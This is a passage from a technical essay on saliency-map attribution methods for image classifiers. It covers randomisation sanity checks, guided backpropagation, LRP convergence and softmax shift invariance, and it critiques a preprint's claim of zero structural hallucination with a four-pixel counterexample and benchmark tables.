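Sundararajan and Taly replied that the sign is part of the output of integrated gradients, and that the method passes the randomisation test when the comparison keeps the sign. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept this reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The reply helps less if the user's software displays absolute values, because the user will still see a bird in the map.

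The 2018 results also need two corrections. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, the maps depend on the early layers, but guided backpropagation still fails because its map stays the same when only the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised. Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were at the most similar end of the scale, alongside those of the two failing methods.

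A method can pass the weight-randomisation check and still hallucinate regions, because the check only tests whether its maps depend on the weights, not whether they highlight the right places. Grad-CAM maps change when the weights change, but they still highlight the strip of the image that the masked VGG-16 cannot use.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

An ordinary backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU only if that unit was active when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed how this extra requirement affects the maps from an untrained network.

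Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ random filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a linear layer with random weights $V_{ij}$. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, a class logit is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

The backward pass then draws the following on patch $j$:

$$\sum_{i \,:\, w_i \cdot y_j > 0} h(V_{ij})\, w_i$$

For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V) = \text{ReLU}(V)$, so the negative weights drop out.

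The sum includes only active filters, and a filter is active when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The active filters therefore resemble the patch on average, even though each one is random. If the entries of the filters are normally distributed with standard deviation $c$, the average of $w_i$ (counting inactive filters as zero) is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

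which is a faint copy of the patch. The plain gradient multiplies these copies by weights that are positive as often as negative, so they cancel and leave noise. This is the right answer for a network that knows nothing. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive weights, so they add up. Putting all the patches back in place reproduces the photograph, with its local contrast evened out because every patch comes back with the same length. The chosen class makes no difference. It is the same fault as with the pixel that entered the output as $\text{ReLU}(x_3) - \text{ReLU}(x_3)$.

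The copy is good only if there are enough filters for the averages to converge. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1, which is why convolutional networks give such crisp pictures. A network needs far more hidden units when each one covers the whole image instead of a small patch. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, 70,000 such units recovered a shrunken photograph less well than 64 small filters recovered a full-sized one.

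In a trained network, the first filters mostly respond to edges. Patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. The result is a selective drawing of the image, which looks much more like an explanation than a plain copy would. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by loading the trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. The background faded as they added trained convolutional layers. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, using trained rather than random fully connected layers made almost no difference.

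They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". The plain gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

A map that looks like an edge drawing can still depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues derive the gradient for a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge the pattern of active units differs. The edges in this map correctly show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

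### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several methods that replace the gradient with a "relevance" signal. The simplest case is the $z^+$ rule, used in some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so every layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

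Long products of such matrices lose information about where they started. Suppose every layer has two neurons and divides relevance according to

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation for "cat" starts as $(1, 0)$ and the explanation for "dog" as $(0, 1)$. After one layer the signals are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, which are easy to tell apart. After ten layers they are $(0.6004, 0.3996)$ and $(0.5994, 0.4006)$. These are both close to a 60:40 split, so the explanation barely depends on which class the user asked about.

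Sixt and colleagues prove the general result that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix sends every starting vector in the same direction, so the last layers can change only the overall strength of the map, and rescaling for display removes that difference. Convergence is slower for convolutional layers than for fully connected ones, because each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours.

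The effect is visible in networks of ordinary depth. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical for a picture of both animals. Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for the correct class and a random class across 200 ImageNet images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass.

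One proposed fix uses an ordinary rule for the fully connected layers and positive-weighted relevance only for the convolutional layers. The map for VGG-16 then changes when the weights change, but mostly in the brightness of whole areas. The fine detail stays the same because it comes from the convolutional layers, where the convergence still happens.

The matrix argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues rely on the earlier theory for that method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single explanation for guided backpropagation, LRP and the related method RectGrad. It studies how closely the backward signal aligns with the input, and does not require non-negative matrices.

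These methods stayed popular partly because the fault is hard to see on the usual datasets. Most ImageNet pictures show one object, so a map that outlines whatever is in the picture also outlines the right object. Sixt and colleagues add that the fault may matter little in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features may be enough to predict the disease, and there is no competing object to confuse with the evidence.

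### Does the test depend on the task?

If most images contain one object, the randomisation test itself has a problem. A trained digit classifier should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, since nothing else is in the image. The two maps would then be similar and both correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the comparison in this way. They propose to average over tasks:

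$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[ S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big] \cdot \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$ and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random one. If $\Lambda(x)$ is zero, the choice between a trained and a random network has no average effect on the map.

They then designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a drawing of the whole image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. A ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate on these pairs. In the examples they print, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

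This shows that guided backpropagation can pass a randomisation test, so "independent of the model" was too strong. The theory of Nie and colleagues would also predict this result, since trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive the backward pass. A network trained to ignore baboons could learn to filter them out in its early layers. But the experiment compares a trained network with an entirely random one, which leaves open whether the map responds to the last layers, where guided backpropagation fails. The espresso also determined the label by design, so the experiment did not need to compare maps for two different classes in the same network.

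Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the revised test, which may therefore be too weak to distinguish between them. They do not claim that this result vindicates guided backpropagation.

### What a randomised network keeps

Binder and colleagues start from a different puzzle. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the randomisation test. Yet when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images, these methods predicted the fall in the network's output substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. (Five of the six researchers also wrote the 2015 paper on LRP, so they have a stake in the question.)

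Part of the gap comes from the measure of similarity. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two matching patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. For identical patches the factor is 1. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is zero, and the factor is close to zero. A "method" that ignored both the image and the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their success in the test may come from the noise.

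The test also wrongly assumes that randomising the top layers should change the map completely, when a good map should keep some of its features. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the upper layers are, so its score should be zero before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of neurons have random weights and one group's activations are at least ten times the other's, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next neuron, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

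Networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class logits before and after were still strongly correlated, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. An LRP map that barely changed was therefore faithful to the network's behaviour.

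They don't reject the idea that the map should respond if the model does. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, and warn against ranking methods by the size of that effect. This seems right, but it doesn't vindicate the methods that failed for other reasons. Comparing the maps for two classes leaves the network intact and changes only the logit being explained. Some overlap is reasonable because both classes depend on the same lower layers, but near-identical maps for a cat and a spaniel are much harder to defend.

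A good score on the blurring test doesn't show that a saliency map follows the model, because a drawing of the main object would also score well on photographs with only one object.

### The check in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation check is now routine and has several versions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists tests that randomise the whole network at once, individual layers separately, or successive layers from the top or bottom. It also describes a 2024 revision by Hedström and colleagues that averages the result over noisy copies of the input to stabilise the maps. This should weaken the objection about noise, but it doesn't address what the randomised network keeps.

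The result of a weight-randomisation test can depend heavily on which version is used. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied three versions to a masking method on a comparison of a bee and a fly. At the fourth layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when weights had been shuffled from the top layer down, $-0.18$ when they had been shuffled from the bottom layer up, and 0.92 when only the fourth layer was shuffled. The last figure could mean that the method ignores the layer or that the layer matters little to the output, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

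Researchers still tend to treat the result as a grade for the method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and calls the check a "complementary diagnostic tool". It then randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and says the version of its method with the lowest similarity performs "best". *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation, so a noisier map can again get a higher score.

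The masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like the output of an edge detector, and the paper uses the check only to test for this. It randomised every weight in the network and recomputed the masks for 100 ImageNet images. The new masks had an average correlation of 0.278 with the originals, and the highlighted areas overlapped by only about 4%. This is decent evidence that the masks do more than trace edges. But randomising every weight is the easiest version of the check to pass, and it can't show whether the masks depend on the layers that choose the class.

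*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, sums up the current position fairly. It treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, but still records guided backpropagation as failing them.

### Same probabilities, different maps

The opposite check keeps the network's predictions fixed and looks for changes in the map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a simple way to carry it out. The softmax turns logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

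$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The numerator and every term in the denominator gain a factor of $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every possible image, but the gradient of each logit becomes

$$\nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, its gradient can add any pattern to the map. (Kim and colleagues' objection to CAM, where subtracting 1 from every local score altered the heat map, is a special case with a constant shift.)

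Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has logits $(3x_1, 0)$, and a second network adds $g(x) = 10x_2$ to both logits. The table compares the two networks at the image $x = (1, 1)$.

| | Original network | After adding $10x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (3, 0) | (13, 10) |
| Probability of class 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Gradient of logit 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Gradient of logit 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 10) |
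| Gradient of logit 1 minus logit 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of class 1 | (0.14, 0) | (0.14, 0) |

In the second network, pixel 2 dominates the maps for both classes, although changing it cannot alter either probability. Whether this counts as a hallucinated region depends on which output the map explains. Pixel 2 does raise the first logit, so the gradient describes that logit correctly, but it is a mistake to read the gradient as an explanation of the prediction.

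Changing the attribution method doesn't help. Integrated gradients and occlusion with a black baseline both give $(3, 10)$ for the first logit of the second network. A deletion test can even make this map look correct, because setting pixel 2 to zero lowers the logit from 13 to 3, although the probability stays at 95.3%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend also recording the change in probability or accuracy in deletion tests.

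Ordinary classifiers can have this shift. In most of them, the last layer computes each logit as $w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$, where $h(x)$ is a list of features. Adding the same vector $u$ to every $w_i$ adds $u \cdot h(x)$ to every logit. Under plain gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the updates to the $w_i$ sum to zero, so their average stays at its random starting value and training does not remove this common part. With a thousand classes, the random starting weights average to nearly zero, so the shift may well be small.

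### Why the gradients look sensible anyway

Logit gradients usually resemble the object in the picture, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits also happen to model what images in each class look like. If $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the probability density of images in class $i$, the gradient of $f_i$ points towards more typical images of that class. A map could then look meaningful because the network has learned the structure of the data, yet show little about how the network separates one class from another.

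They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training versions of a ResNet-18 whose implicit density fitted the data better or worse. The versions with a better fit had clearer gradient maps, and the version with a worse fit had the noisiest. Accuracy did not follow the same order. The standard network reached 78.0%, while the clearest maps came from networks at 72.2% and 76.6% and the noisiest from one at 74.9%.

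In the most informative experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to explain the standard one. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how well the standard network still classified the images. The maps from the two better-fitting networks identified unimportant pixels more reliably than the standard network's own gradients did. This is weak evidence that those maps describe the standard network's reasoning, because the test may reward any map that cleanly separates object from background. But the result shows that a map can score well even when it comes from a different model than the one it is meant to explain.

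### Explaining a difference or a probability

The last two rows of the table show how to remove the shift. In a difference between two logits, $g$ cancels before anyone takes a gradient:

$$\nabla(\tilde f_i - \tilde f_j) = \nabla(f_i - f_j)$$

The log-probability works too, because its gradient subtracts the average logit gradient, weighted by the probabilities:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

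Adding $g$ contributes $\nabla g$ to the first term and $\sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to the second. This sum also equals $\nabla g$ because the probabilities add up to one.

A logit difference requires choosing a second class, and a map for "dog rather than cat" can differ from one for "dog rather than wolf". The log-probability requires no such choice, but its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In the example, this gradient is 0.14 for pixel 1 at $x_1 = 1$ and only 0.0004 at $x_1 = 3$, while the gradient of the logit difference stays at 3. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that leftover noise from training can easily dominate gradients this small.

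Models with nearly identical probabilities can have very different gradients. Adding the ripple $\epsilon \sin(m x_1)$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the change in the loss is too small to notice, but the gradient for pixel 1 can change by 10. Integrated gradients is much less sensitive to the ripple because it averages the gradient along a line, which smooths out the ripple and changes the pixel's score by at most 0.002.

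### Networks that agree on every real image

The cancellation requires $g$ to be the same for every class. Suppose instead that pixel 2 lies in a border that is black in every image the classifier will receive. The logits $(3x_1, 0)$ and $(3x_1 + 10x_2, 0)$ then give the same probabilities for all of those images, but the gradient of the logit difference is $(3, 0)$ for the first network and $(3, 10)$ for the second. Taking the gradient of the log-probability doesn't remove this discrepancy, because the networks give different probabilities when pixel 2 is not black.

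Replacing pixel 2 has no effect on the output if the replacement values come from real images, but it can if they are unrestricted. For the second network, integrated gradients and occlusion both assign pixel 2 zero with a black baseline and $-5$ with a mid-grey one. The baseline therefore determines whether the map reflects behaviour that no real image would trigger.

The same ambiguity arises without a black border. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal. If $x_1 = x_2$ in every training image, the logits $3x_1$, $3x_2$ and $100x_1 - 97x_2$ are equal on all of these images, but their gradients are $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(100, -97)$. The training images determine only that the two weights add up to 3. The gradient map shows how the network divides that total between the pixels, but that division does not affect its prediction for any image with $x_1 = x_2$.

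## A claimed guarantee of zero structural hallucination

Networks that agree on every real photograph can have different gradients, but a gradient is always exactly zero at any pixel on which the output does not depend. Shu, an independent researcher, builds on this fact in the preprint about turning a network's internal signals back into pictures. The introduction to its first version, from April 2026, lists "zero structural hallucination" among the theorems. The revised version, current in October 2026, makes narrower claims. It proves that a raw backward signal stays within the pixels that influenced it, but the method displays a corrected signal, for which the revision proves much less. A network with four pixels is enough to show that the guarantee for the raw signal would be false for the corrected one.

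### Inventing a detail and crediting the wrong one

Shu's method performs feature inversion, which tries to recover a photograph from the activations it produced inside a network. A hallucination in feature inversion is a detail that the available signal does not support. For example, a decoder trained on thousands of cats may add whiskers to a blurred cat because cats usually have them. In an attribution map, a hallucination is credit assigned to the wrong part of what is actually in the photograph.

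A method can avoid inventing detail and still credit the wrong pixels, and the reverse is also possible. A perfect copy of the photograph contains no invented detail, but as an attribution map it would credit the whole image. An orange smear over exactly the pixels the network used would be a good attribution map, even though it would be a terrible reconstruction.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose an internal signal equals pixel 1, and that pixels 1 and 2, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs. If the signal is 1, the best linear guess is 1 for pixel 1 and 0.9 for pixel 2, so a good reconstruction colours both. An attribution map should leave pixel 2 blank, because changing it never changes the signal. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) derives this kind of estimate for a whole layer from the covariances of its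 activations. Under a Gaussian model, the estimate equals the average of the inputs that could have produced the signal. That average is a sensible reconstruction, but it doesn't show what the signal depends on.

### Sending a channel back to the pixels

A convolutional network consists of a first layer or two, called the stem, followed by several stages. Each stage produces many feature maps, also called channels. The Jacobian of a stage is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Its transpose, also called the adjoint, carries a signal from the outputs back to the inputs.

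To draw a picture of one channel, Shu starts with the channel's activations $h_q$, where $q$ runs over its cells, and sets all other channels to zero. Sending this through the transposed Jacobians down to the image gives the raw vector-Jacobian product (VJP):

$$\text{VJP} = \sum_q h_q \nabla_X h_q = \nabla_X\, \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_q h_q^2$$

A cell with an activation of 3 thus contributes three times its gradient. The result shows which small changes to the pixels would raise the channel's total squared activation.

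The raw signal produces poor images. Many stages halve the resolution by evaluating filters only at every second position, and the backward pass fills the skipped positions with zeros, which can leave a periodic pattern. Shu adds that a small disturbance can completely change the pattern of a weak signal. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) similarly argue in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that visualising a deep network by its gradients often gives brittle or adversarial-looking features.

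Shu's remedy is the Local Adjoint Corrector, which adjusts the signal at each boundary between stages and once more at the image itself. It treats each grid, or plane, of the backward signal separately. For a plane $v$ with mean $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it returns

$$\text{LAC}(v) = \gamma\, \frac{v - \bar v}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The corrector first subtracts the plane's mean and divides by its standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. Each plane has one scale and one offset, whichever channel the signal came from. Shu trains only these numbers and keeps the network itself frozen.

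The method reconstructs the photograph by adding up the pictures of all channels in a stage, weighting each by its channel's average absolute activation as a share of the total. Training adjusts the scales and offsets for 10,000 steps to bring the deepest stage's sum as close as possible to the original pixels.

The reconstructions resemble the photographs much more closely than the raw signal does. On ImageNet, their structural similarity to the photograph (SSIM, times 100) was between 34.6 and 43.2 on four networks, compared with 2.5 to 4.8 for the raw signal and 12.0 to 18.5 for a separately trained decoder. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, whether they scored higher than the decoder depended on the size at which Shu compared the images. With a ResNet-18, the decoder scored 0.603 and the reconstructions 0.329 on the enlarged images, but after the same outputs were shrunk back to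 32 by 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.275 and the reconstructions 0.444.

All of this measures inversion. The training rewards reproducing the whole photograph, including any background the network didn't use to choose a class.

### What the revised version proves

The main result concerns the effective receptive field of a channel, $\text{EF}(X)$. This is the set of pixels that have a nonzero gradient to at least one active cell of the channel for the image $X$:

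$$\text{EF}(X) = \bigcup_{q\,:\,h_q(X) \neq 0} \text{supp}\big(\nabla_X h_q(X)\big)$$

Here "supp" stands for a map's support, its nonzero pixels. Theorem 1 of the revised version states that

$$\text{supp}(\text{VJP}) \subseteq \text{EF}(X)$$

The raw VJP is the sum of the terms $h_q \nabla_X h_q$. At a pixel outside the effective receptive field, every term is zero, because inactive cells have $h_q = 0$ and active cells have zero gradient with respect to that pixel. This proves the theorem for any network, trained or untrained, wherever the derivatives exist. The map can be smaller than the receptive field because contributions from different cells may cancel.

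This is a property of gradients in general rather than of Shu's method. The plain gradient of a single active cell satisfies it trivially.

Corollary 1 concerns a single corrector. If $D$ takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, then

$$D\,\text{LAC}(v) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}\, Dv$$

The mean and the offset are constant across the plane, so subtracting one pixel from its neighbour cancels them and leaves only the scaling. A corrector therefore cannot create an edge where its input was flat.

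For the full chain of correctors, the revision has only Lemma 1. Let $S$ be the set of pixels that have a nonzero gradient to *any* output of the stem. The lemma states that neighbouring pixels in the final reconstruction can differ only in $S$ or at most one pixel outside it. This holds whatever the earlier correctors did, because the last transposed Jacobian can only add up gradients of stem outputs, which are all zero outside $S$. Taking differences between neighbours can extend a pattern by one pixel, and the final corrector only rescales those differences.

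Theorem 1 limits the raw picture to the pixels that influenced this channel's active cells. Lemma 1 is not specific to the channel and limits the edges in the corrected picture only to pixels that influence anything in the first layers.

### A counterexample with four pixels

The revised preprint does not claim that the corrected picture stays within a channel's receptive field, and the following example, which is not in the preprint, shows why it could not. An image has four pixels, and the stem computes

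$$u_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad u_2 = 2x_3 + x_4$$

A channel in the next stage copies $u_1$ and does not use $u_2$, so pixels 3 and 4 are disconnected from the channel. If the channel's activation is 1, the signal that arrives back at the stem's output is $(1, 0)$.

Without correctors, the transposed weights turn the signal $(1, 0)$ into $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, in agreement with Theorem 1. With a corrector ($\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$), the signal's mean and standard deviation are both one half, so it becomes $(1, -1)$. The transposed weights then spread the $-1$ over pixels 3 and 4.

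| Step | Without correctors | With correctors |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at the stem's output | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Signal at the four pixels | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −2, −1) |
| After the final corrector | none applied | (1.26, 0.63, −1.26, −0.63) |

Pixel 3 is a hallucinated region in the strongest sense, because it has exactly the same magnitude as pixel 1 even though no value of pixel 3 could change the channel.

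The other two results do not rule this out. The corrector changed the difference between the two cells from $-1$ to $-2$, which is the rescaling that Corollary 1 describes. The problem arose because the corrector turned a zero into a $-1$, which the next set of weights turned into structure. Lemma 1 also holds, but it allows any picture here because all four pixels influence the stem.

A learned offset cannot repair this in general. In a plane of four cells, centring and scaling turn the zeros in $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ into $-0.58$ and the zeros in $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ into $-1$. Restoring the zeros would take an offset of 0.58 in the first case and 1 in the second, but each plane uses the same offset for every image and source channel.

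An offset can also produce a full-contrast picture for a channel that did not respond to the image at all. The backward signal of such a channel is $(0, 0)$. The corrector returns $(\beta, \beta)$, which becomes $(2\beta, \beta, 2\beta, \beta)$ at the pixels. If $\beta$ is positive and not tiny, the final corrector (again with $\gamma = 1$ and no offset of its own) stretches this to $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The reconstruction of the photograph gives this picture a weight of zero, so it does no harm there.

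A theorem of zero structural hallucination for the complete method would therefore have to exclude these cases by assuming, for example, that the correctors neither centre nor offset the signal. Zeros would then stay zero, and a pixel whose paths all have weight zero would remain blank. The picture could still show pixels outside the effective receptive field. If pixel 3 enters two planes with weights $+1$ and $-1$, and the next layer adds the planes, the pixel's true gradient is zero. If the correctors multiply the two planes by 2 and 1, the pixel's value becomes $2 - 1 = 1$.

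In practice, *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* uses an estimator that neither centres the signal nor fits an additive offset, which avoids the problem in the four-pixel example. However, an estimator that learns correlations between inputs can still colour a pixel that the signal doesn't depend on, as with the two correlated pixels above.

Another option is to correct only the final picture. By Theorem 1 and Corollary 1, its edges would then stay within one pixel of the channel's own receptive field. But the internal correctors, which break this containment, also seem to be what makes the pictures clear. On a ResNet-50 with photographs of pets, Shu measured an SSIM of 0.119 for the raw signal, 0.518 with internal correctors alone, and 0.482 after adding the corrector at the image. In the main comparison, the raw signal scored only 0.035 on the same network and dataset,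 so the two runs must differ in some way.

### How little containment rules out

Even where containment holds, it excludes few pixels. The stem's filters usually cover the whole image. ConvNeXt, one of the four networks in the preprint, first divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and applies its filters to each. Lemma 1 can exclude a pixel only if it influences no stem output for the given image, which would be rare in a photograph.

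Theorem 1 is more informative for early stages, where each cell responds to a small window, but windows grow quickly with depth. On the last grid of a ResNet, neighbouring cells lie 32 pixels apart, so a single 3 by 3 filter adds 64 pixels to the width of the window. In ResNet-50, the final windows are more than 400 pixels wide and the image is only 224, so almost any active cell can respond to almost any pixel. A map of such a channel could highlight the entire photograph without violating the theorem.

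The theorem also applies to individual channels rather than to the class score. In the masked VGG-16, the unseen strip still lies in the effective receptive field of every channel that is active there, so a picture of the channel can correctly include it. If someone used that picture to explain the class score, it would contain the same false highlight as Grad-CAM's map. A channel can also respond to a pixel but have no weight for the class being explained.

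A pixel outside the effective receptive field may still matter. The field depends on gradients at one image, so it can miss a pixel that has no local effect, like pixel 1 of the three-pixel network. Excluding such a pixel from a map would leave out relevant information without preventing a hallucination.

Containment also doesn't measure how much of an activation comes from the pixels. A channel may be active because of its biases, which are constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the image. *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan, Cheung and Choe, 2021) accounts for them by placing the image in a larger space that also contains the biases of all convolutional layers, so that an adjoint operator can reconstruct a unit's activation. Shu's theorem does not need this because it concerns only where the raw signal can be nonzero.

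### From channel pictures to a class map

To explain a class, Shu adds up the pictures $\tilde V_i$ of the last-stage channels, each multiplied by the weight $w_i$ that the classifier gives to that channel's average activation:

$$\hat X^{(c)} = \sum_i w_i \tilde V_i$$

The saliency map shows the magnitude of this sum at each pixel, taken over the three colours.

Using magnitudes weakens the link to the proofs, since Corollary 1 and Lemma 1 only control differences. Suppose two pixels have the values 3 and $-1$, so the first is brighter in the map. Adding $-2$ to both gives 1 and $-3$. Their difference is still 4, but the second pixel is now brighter. The final corrector adds such a constant to every channel's picture, and the class map sums these constants using the class weights. An offset that leaves the edges unchanged can therefore reverse the order in which a deletion test removes the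 pixels.

Taking magnitudes also discards the sign. If one channel with a positive weight shows the bird and another with a negative weight shows the ground, their weighted sum is the bird minus the ground, but the map highlights both.

The class map can also misrepresent how much each channel contributes to the logit. The logit adds up each channel's weight times its average activation, but the correctors give every channel's picture roughly the same contrast. If two channels both have a weight of 1 and their average activations are 10 and 0.1, they contribute 10 and 0.1 to the logit. Yet they have about the same influence on the class map, because the formula multiplies their pictures by $w_i$ alone. It omits the activation weights that suppress weak channels in the reconstruction of the photograph. A nearly inactive channel, whose picture may owe much to the correctors' offsets, could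 therefore account for a large part of the map.

### Why the background cancels

Individual channel pictures show nearly the whole scene, and so do the partial sums over positive and negative weights. Only the total of the two sums concentrates on the object. For ConvNeXt on bird photographs, each partial sum had 42.5% of its squared brightness on the bird, and the total had 72.2%. The objects in Shu's two datasets take up about 40% to 55% of the image, so the partial sums favour the bird hardly more than uniform brightness would.

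Shu explains this by splitting each picture into a shared scene and a remainder:

$$\tilde V_i = C_i B + \delta_i$$

Here $B$ is the shared scene, $C_i$ is the amount of it in channel $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the part specific to that channel. The scene's total weight in the class map is $\sum_i w_i C_i$. If the positive and negative terms in this sum nearly cancel, the scene fades and the channel-specific parts become visible. The preprint calls this destructive interference and presents it as an account of how the classifier combines its channels.

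The split is only algebra, and the measurements support a large shared component. On average, a single pattern accounted for 77.4% of the squared brightness of a bird photograph's channel pictures. After Shu subtracted the average picture from each channel, the leading pattern's share fell to 13.4%, slightly below the strongest scrambled control's 14.7%.

It is less clear that the shared scene comes from the network. All the channel pictures pass through the same correctors, which can spread a signal to places that a channel ignored. Shu measured how evenly each picture's squared brightness covered the image, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. Trained correctors scored 0.894 on the birds and untrained ones 0.869, so most of the spread was there before training. Either the correctors or wide receptive fields could cause this spread, and distinguishing between them would require the same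 measurement on the raw signal.

The training objective also changes the pictures. Adding a weak penalty on spread-out pictures lowered the evenness score from 0.894 to 0.739 but raised the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.378 to 0.472. On the pet photographs, the evenness fell from 0.899 to 0.826 and the SSIM fell slightly. The network and the images did not change in either comparison. How much of a photograph a channel appears to contain therefore depends partly on how the correctors were trained, which is undesirable in a map of the network's evidence.

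### Results against the CAM methods

Despite these gaps in the theory, the class map beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM in the usual deletion and insertion tests, which Shu ran on ConvNeXt using the birds and the pets. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.164 on the birds and 0.384 on the pets, compared with 0.409 and 0.571 for the best of the other three. Its insertion scores were higher than the best competitor's by 13.4 percentage points on the birds and 7.1 points on the pets.

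The localisation results were mixed. "Overlap" in the table measures how well the thresholded map matches the animal's outline, and "pointing" measures how often the brightest pixel falls on the animal. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Overlap, birds | Pointing, birds | Overlap, pets | Pointing, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.294 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
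| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.409 |
| Adjoint inversion | 0.319 | 0.888 | 0.428 | 0.460 |

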